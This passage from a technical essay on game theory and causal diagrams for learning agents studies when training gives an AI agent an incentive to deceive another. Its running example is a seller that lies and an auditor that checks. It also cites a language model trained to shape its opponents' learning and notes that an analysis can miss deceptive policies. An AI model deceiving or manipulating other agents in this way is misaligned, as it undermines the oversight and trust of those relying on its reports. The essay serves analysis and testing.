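The forum post *Infra-Bayesian haggling* considers agents that play the same game repeatedly. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others will behave. Among the hypotheses that fit its experience, it picks one that would allow the highest payoff. It plays the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then picks again. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents start by defecting because each hopes to exploit the other. As those hopes fail, they aim for lower payoffs, and two similar agents may end up cooperating.

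The post proves that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true and the agent is patient enough, the agent eventually earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees. It only conjectures that two haggling agents will settle either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome, where neither can do better without hurting the other, or on an outcome where one agent gets only what it can guarantee itself and the other plays a best response.

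If the conjecture is right, the auditor may end up trusting every report while the seller lies up to 25% of the time. If the seller lied more often, the auditor would lose more than the 0.5 per report it would lose by always checking. They could also settle on complete honesty. The rate of lying would depend on which hypotheses each agent starts with and how quickly it gives them up.

With three or more players, some can form a coalition and settle early, and the post gives an example where the result is not Pareto-optimal. The hypotheses must also let an agent recover from any mistake, which rules out opponents that never forgive a defection. In a comment below the post, the researcher who guided the work calls the outcome a "haggling equilibrium" but says the argument is informal and lacks even a rigorous conjecture.

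### Choosing a concept

The last column of the table applies each concept to the seller and the auditor.

| Concept | Always exists? | Cost of computing it | Dependence on the learning rule | Seller's rate of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink equilibrium | Yes | Nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table | Assumes agents improve one at a time | No figure |
| Attractor of the replicator dynamics | Yes | No efficient general method known | Specific to the rule, though some results carry over | No single figure |
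| α-Rank | Yes | Polynomial in the number of pure profiles | Specific to an evolutionary process and its α | 35–50% for the values of α above |
| Cyclic equilibrium | Yes | Value iteration often finds one, without a general guarantee | None, but agents must share a schedule | 20% |
| Haggling equilibrium | Unproved | Unknown | Specific to one algorithm | 0–25%, if the conjecture holds |

The computation needed for sinks and α-Rank looks small because it is measured against the size of the full payoff table, which diagrams are meant to avoid. An agent that sees five yes-or-no facts before making one yes-or-no decision has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) pure policies, and the graph needs a point for every combination of the agents' policies. Hakim and colleagues note that finding sinks directly from several kinds of compact description is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than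 finding a Nash equilibrium. An analyst with a large diagram would therefore have to choose a small set of policies to compare, and could miss a deceptive policy outside that set.

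## Which graphical predictions survive without equilibrium

Some predictions from a diagram hold throughout training, whether or not the agents settle. Most of these are negative predictions that a change to one part of the game cannot affect a particular agent. Hammond and colleagues prove such results for agents that play best responses. They do not extend the results to learners, but we can do so from their definitions.

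### Changes that cannot reach a learner

Consider a learner that makes one decision per episode. It observes something, acts and receives a reward, and its algorithm uses nothing else to update its policy. The probability of any particular record of an episode is

P(observations) × π(action | observations) × P(reward | action, observations),

where π is the learner's current policy. The rest of the game, including the other agents' policies, affects the learner only through the first and last terms.

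Best-response relevance, the test for whether a mechanism can alter an agent's best responses, depends on the same two terms. If a mechanism is irrelevant by this test, neither term depends on it, whatever the policies and payoffs. As long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, changing the mechanism therefore does not change the probabilities of the learner's first record. The policy after the first update then has the same probabilities as before, so the second record does too, and so on through training. The argument does not require the learner to find a best response, so it also covers learners that cycle or stop early.

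In the job market, for example, the cost of university enters only the worker's utility. Suppose the firm trains its hiring system on workers whose behaviour is fixed. If the cost of university doubles, the firm still sees the same degrees and earns the same profits, so its hiring system learns the same policy at the same speed.

A mechanism is relevant to a decision in the best-response sense exactly when a directed path leads from its node to something the agent observes or to a utility that the decision can affect. Checking for such a path can replace the full d-separation test here because any other path from the mechanism runs into a collider, which the agent's observations can open only if the mechanism already influences those observations.

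The test should be applied to the diagram, not to the best responses themselves. If an auditor checks 80% of reports, honesty is the seller's best response whether the fine for a detected lie is 1 or 3. But lying lowers the seller's average payoff by 0.6 with the lower fine and by 2.2 with the higher one, so a policy gradient seller initially moves away from lying almost four times as fast with the higher fine. The diagram correctly shows that the fine matters, because the fine is part of the seller's utility.

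The analyst must also account for rewards that the agent cannot influence. Suppose a government pays the seller 2 for every report, true or false. The subsidy never changes the seller's best response, but it can change what a simple Q-learner does. Let the seller's estimates start at zero, and assume that it always takes the action with the higher estimate and that the auditor checks every report. If the seller lies first, the subsidy turns its loss of 1 into a gain of 1. Its estimate for lying rises above zero, so it never tries honesty, which would have earned 2. Without the subsidy, the first lie would push the estimate below zero and the seller would switch to honesty.

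### Situations that rarely arise

Koller and Milch's older test, strategic relevance, leaves out how often each observation occurs because it assumes that agents choose sensibly in every situation. Hammond and colleagues point out that the share of hard workers in the job market is therefore not strategically relevant to the worker's decision, though it is relevant in the best-response sense.

The share of workers who are lazy can matter a great deal to a learner. If the firm hires every graduate and 40% of other applicants, a lazy worker earns 3 by going to university and 2 by skipping it, so university is the better choice however many workers are lazy. Suppose the worker learns by multiplicative weights, with separate weights for each temperament, a step size of 0.01 and a 50% initial probability of going to university. Each episode with a lazy worker adds 0.01 to the log-odds that lazy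 workers go. If half of all workers are lazy, 1,000 episodes raise the probability to 99%. If only 1% are lazy, 1,000 episodes raise it to 52%, and reaching 99% takes 50,000.

The share of hard-working workers can even change the final policy if the learner must use one rule for both temperaments. Suppose the firm hires 70% of non-graduates. Going to university then raises a hard worker's payoff by 0.5 and lowers a lazy worker's by 0.5. Such a learner will send everybody to university if most workers are hard-working, and nobody if most are lazy.

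The same applies to opportunities to deceive. An agent that meets such an opportunity once in 10,000 episodes learns little from training about whether to take it. An analyst predicting a trained agent's behavior should therefore use best-response relevance, even though strategic relevance is usually the better guide to optimal play.

### When the other agents are learning too

So far we have held the other agents' policies fixed. If they also learn, a change can affect an agent indirectly, as the seller's fine affects the auditor. To find where this can happen, we draw an arrow from each mechanism to every decision rule it is relevant to, and look for chains of these arrows.

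If no chain leads from a mechanism to an agent's decision rule, changing the mechanism cannot affect that agent's training, even if every agent is learning. An agent is "reachable" if some chain leads from the mechanism to its decision rule. No reachable agent can influence what an unreachable agent observes or earns, because the chain would then extend to the unreachable agent. The unreachable agents' training data therefore has the same distribution whatever the reachable agents learn.

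Suppose an insurer uses the auditor's published findings to price a policy for some other company. The insurer's decisions affect neither the seller nor the auditor. If the insurer's costs double, its prices may change, but the seller and the auditor will keep cycling as they would have otherwise. We can predict this without knowing where the cycle goes or which learning rule the agents use. But a change in the fine can affect all three agents.

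We can infer little from the result about the seller and the auditor on their own, because each affects the other, so a change to either one's payoffs can affect both. The result is most useful when influence runs in one direction, as when one system's output feeds a second system that sends nothing back.

A developer can test such a prediction precisely. The developer gives each agent and each chance event its own stream of random numbers, then trains the whole system twice from the same seeds, once with the change and once without. An agent that the change cannot reach should have the same policy in both runs at every step. Any difference means the diagram leaves out a connection.

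### Connections that training adds

Such connections often come from the training software. If a developer uses one neural network for both the insurer and the auditor, training on the insurer's rewards changes weights that the auditor also uses. Changing the insurer's costs can then change the auditor's behavior, even though no arrow in the game's graph connects them.

Centralised critics, the networks that algorithms such as MADDPG use to estimate future rewards from all the agents' actions, have a similar effect. If the auditor's critic takes the insurer's prices as input, a chance correlation between those prices and the auditor's rewards can distort the critic's estimates and, in turn, the auditor's policy. The analyst should then treat all the critic's inputs as part of the auditor's data. Developers usually discard the critic after training, so a diagram of the deployed system would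 not show this connection.

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which leaving out part of a learning system reverses the conclusion. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If an analyst treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its goal, the diagram wrongly suggests that the system has no incentive to influence its environment or its reward, even though developers train it to earn reward. Kenton and colleagues credit this objection to Christiano, who raised it privately in 2019 as a reason to doubt this kind of analysis. Their method for discovering agents identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, which influence the environment together. It also shows that a change in how actions affect the environment reaches the actor only through the critic.

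Learning can also connect one episode to the next. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a red agent's action affects only a blue agent's payoff, while the blue agent's action affects the red agent's payoff. Within one episode, the red agent cannot affect its own payoff, and their algorithm misclassifies its decision as a chance event. But the red agent's policy influences the blue agent's policy, which determines the red agent's payoff. Kenton and colleagues' assumptions exclude agents that exploit this influence, and they leave open which agents would learn to do so. The language model that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained to shape its opponents did learn to exploit this kind of influence. For such an agent, the analyst has to look for chains in a diagram that covers many episodes.

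### Why it is harder to show that an incentive exists

An agent has no incentive to deceive another under any payoffs if the diagram contains no path by which it could gain from doing so, but when there is such a path, only some payoffs create the incentive. Suppose customers return the goods whenever the seller lies, so that a lie the auditor trusts earns the seller −0.2 instead of +1. The diagram stays the same, but the seller now does better by being honest, whatever the auditor does.

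Even with the original payoffs, the seller's incentive to lie appears and disappears as the auditor's policy changes. When their policies cycle under the replicator dynamics, lying is the better choice for the seller exactly half the time. An analyst who examined a single checkpoint might therefore find an incentive to lie or an incentive to be honest, depending on the checkpoint.

Hammond and colleagues note that the existing graphical tests for incentives cover a single agent making a single decision. For games with several agents, they suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in any rational outcome. For learners, we could ask whether an agent has the incentive at any point during training. This is a stricter standard for declaring a system safe, because learners can pass through policies that are not part of any equilibrium.

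An agent with an incentive may fail to act on it, as the red soldier in Rescue the General seems to have done when it learned from the game's rewards alone. A claim that training will produce deception therefore needs evidence about the payoffs, the other agents' behaviour and what the algorithm can learn.

### Actions that learners abandon

Some learning rules, including multiplicative weights, are certain to abandon an action that is worse than another whatever the other agents do. For the seller whose customers return the goods, lying yields a payoff at least 0.2 lower than honesty does. If that seller uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1 and starts by lying half the time, it will lie in fewer than 1% of reports after 230 rounds, even if the auditor behaves erratically or tries to mislead it.

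This can also determine the other agent's behaviour. After at most 70 rounds, the seller lies in less than 20% of reports, and from then on the auditor does better by trusting. An auditor that also uses multiplicative weights will therefore gradually stop checking. This predicts honesty and trust, the game's only equilibrium, without assuming that the agents play an equilibrium.

A player using fictitious play drops a strictly dominated action even sooner, because after its first move it takes only best responses to what it has seen, and a strictly dominated action is never one. Analysts need to be more careful with other learning rules.

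Q-learning offers no such guarantee, because its estimates for different actions can date from different times. In the prisoner's dilemma, a Q-learner may have formed its estimate for cooperating while its opponent cooperated, and its estimate for defecting while its opponent defected. Cooperating then has the higher estimate, although defecting would have earned more in both periods. This helps explain Dolgopolov's finding that Q-learners without memory can keep cooperating.

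Policy gradient can also favour a dominated action for a while if the agent has three or more actions. Suppose the policy gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to an adjustable score. Policy gradient changes each score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage over the average payoff. Suppose three actions always earn 1, 0.8 and −1, and the agent plays them 10%, 50% and 40% of the time. The average payoff is 0.1, so the best action's score rises at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the second-best's at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The second-best action becomes more likely relative to the best because the agent already plays it more often. The guarantee for multiplicative weights therefore doesn't carry over to policy gradient, although the two rules are similar when there are only two actions.

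### Predictions that need convergence

Analysts can also rely on equilibrium when a convergence guarantee covers both the game and the learning rule, but only to predict the quantities guaranteed to converge. Vanishing regret, for example, supports a forecast of the seller's average rate of lying, but not of its rate at the final checkpoint. If the guarantee is compatible with several equilibria, analysts can safely assert only what is true in all of them.

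Without a guarantee, even the direction of an effect can depend on how the agents behave. In their study of home insurance, Hammond and colleagues also consider a stronger reform, which would stop insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices and remove the £38 cost of switching for savvy customers. They calculate that both insurers would then charge £224, leaving customers £20 better off on average than before any reform.

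These prices do not appear to be an equilibrium, because at least one insurer could charge £223 and win its rival's savvy customers. In the model, customers value a policy at £296 and 28% of them never switch. If the insurers take turns to best respond, they undercut each other pound by pound until the smaller one charges £223. The larger one then earns more by charging £296 to its customers who never switch, and the undercutting starts again. By our calculation, customers pay about £259 on average over this cycle, £15 more than before the reform. In the equilibrium where the insurers randomise, customers pay about £235, £9 less than before the reform. A regulator would need to know how the insurers set prices to tell whether the reform would help or harm customers.

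### Putting the learning rule into the model

Hammond and colleagues' rationality relations list the decision rules that each agent might choose. To model learners directly, we can replace these relations with a description of training. Write

Λ(π | θ, π₀, η, T)

for the probability that training ends at policy profile π, given the parameters of the game θ, the initial policies π₀, the learning rates η and the number of episodes T. This probability reflects the random seeds. The probability of an event x is then

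P(x) = Σ Λ(π | θ, π₀, η, T) P(x | π),

where the sum runs over all policy profiles (for continuous policies, it becomes an integral). The learning rule thus provides the probabilities that Hammond and colleagues leave to the analyst.

Λ has to describe all the agents together. Policy gradient learners with random starting policies both end up hunting stag in 32% of runs and both end up hunting hare in the rest. If we modelled each hunter separately, with a 32% chance of choosing stag, we would wrongly predict that the two end up hunting different animals in 44% of runs.

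The developer would estimate Λ by repeating training with different seeds. With 100 runs of the stag hunt, the estimate would typically be off by about five percentage points. With only three runs, there is a 35% chance that all three end the same way, which could easily convince the developer that only one outcome is possible. This seriously limits the method for large models, which few developers can afford to train many times.

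The seeds also give counterfactual questions about training a meaning. We can check whether a particular dishonest seller would have become honest under a heavier fine by repeating its training run with the same seeds and the new fine. This works less well if the learning is chaotic, because a tiny change in the fine could then produce a completely different seller, and we would learn little about fines from the comparison.

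Kenton and colleagues show how a diagram of learning relates to the simpler diagrams that analysts usually draw. They start with a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward for each choice. In a diagram of two rounds, its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. They then remove the first round's choice and reward, and merge the two policies into one node. Observing this node means observing the later policy, but intervening on it means setting the policy in both rounds, so the merged diagram cannot represent a change that someone makes halfway through training.

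In an older framework, *Settable Systems*, White and Chalak (2009) extend Judea Pearl's causal models to cover optimisation, equilibrium and learning, which they consider central to economics. Each variable has two roles, as a cause and as a response. We can therefore ask how the seller would respond if someone set the rate of checking at 30%, and how the auditor would respond if someone set the rate of lying at 50%. Both questions have clear answers, even though no pair of pure policies in this game is stable.

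Hammond and colleagues see the main difference between settable systems and causal games as whether the model specifies the algorithm each agent uses and how the agents arrive at one equilibrium instead of another. A settable system specifies both, so it describes a single outcome where a causal game allows several. They suggest that settable systems may be better suited to the details of machine learning. Adding Λ to a causal game similarly gives the analyst a definite forecast, but the forecast applies only to one training procedure.

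When nobody can write down the payoffs, researchers can use empirical game-theoretic analysis. They collect a set of policies, simulate every combination to estimate the payoffs, and analyse the resulting table as a game. Suppose a developer has saved two sellers, one that lies 5% of the time and one that lies 50%, and two auditors, one that checks 20% of reports and one that checks 80%. In the equilibrium of this two-by-two game, the seller's owner deploys the more dishonest seller a third of the time, and the auditor's owner deploys each auditor half the time. On average, the seller lies 20% of the time and the auditor checks 50% of reports, as in the original game.

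This equilibrium describes owners who choose strategically among finished policies to deploy, and it doesn't predict which policies training will produce. Empirical analysis therefore applies the equilibrium assumption to the owners rather than the agents, which may be more reasonable if the owners can compare the policies before they choose.

### Retraining and continued training

A designer who changes a game can train new agents from scratch or let the existing ones keep learning. Hammond and colleagues do not distinguish between the two in their pre-policy interventions. Kenton and colleagues' experiments are closer to training new agents from scratch.

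The difference can be large when a game has several equilibria. Suppose a designer reduces the payoff for hunting hare in the stag hunt from 3 to 1, which makes stag the better choice whenever the other hunter chooses it more than 20% of the time. If policy gradient learners start again from random policies, the share of runs that end with both hunting stag rises from 32% to 92%. But pairs that have already settled on hare will stay with it, because hare is still the better choice when the other hunter chooses it, so the share among existing pairs stays at 32%.

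If learners cycle, the timing of the change matters too. Take the seller and the auditor on the loop described earlier, where checking swings between 19% and 81%, and raise the fine from 1 to 3 at a moment when the seller lies 20% of the time. Under the replicator dynamics, its effect depends on what the auditor is doing at that moment:

| When the fine rises | Later range of lying |
|---|---|
| Auditor checks 19% of reports | 13% to 28% |
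| Auditor checks 81% of reports | 0.02% to 87% |
| Both restart at 50% | 1% to 64% |

The average is 20% in every row, so the equilibrium forecast is still right about the average. But a regulator who announced the new fine during a burst of strict auditing would make later swings in honesty far wider than one who waited until the auditor had relaxed.

Predictions based on missing chains of arrows do not have this problem. If no chain of arrows leads from a change to an agent, the change cannot affect that agent, whether the designer introduces it before or during training and whatever the agents have learned by then.

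### Matching predictions to tests

The conditions below assume that the diagram includes every connection the training process adds.

| Prediction | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts are independent, given what an observer knows | No open path between them | Look for a correlation in records of play under one fixed policy profile |
| A hidden change will have a certain effect on agents that no longer learn | The policies in use | Apply the change to copies of the agents without further training |
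| A change will not affect how an agent learns | No chain of best-response relevance from the change to the agent | Train twice from the same seeds and compare the agent's policies at every step |
| An agent will abandon an action | Another action that is always better, and a learning rule that reliably abandons dominated actions | Train the agent against opponents chosen to encourage the action |
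| An agent has an incentive to deceive | The payoffs and the other agents' current policies | Freeze the other agents and compare the payoffs for deception and honesty |
| Average behaviour will match equilibrium | Vanishing regret for every agent, and a game where this fixes the averages | Measure each agent's regret over the whole of training |
| The final policies will match a particular equilibrium | A last-iterate guarantee for this game and learning rule, and a reason to expect that equilibrium | Save many checkpoints, repeat with new seeds, and retrain each agent against frozen copies of the others |
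| An announced change will have a certain effect on agents that all adapt | The learning rule, the starting policies and the timing of the change | Compare retraining from scratch with continued training from several checkpoints |
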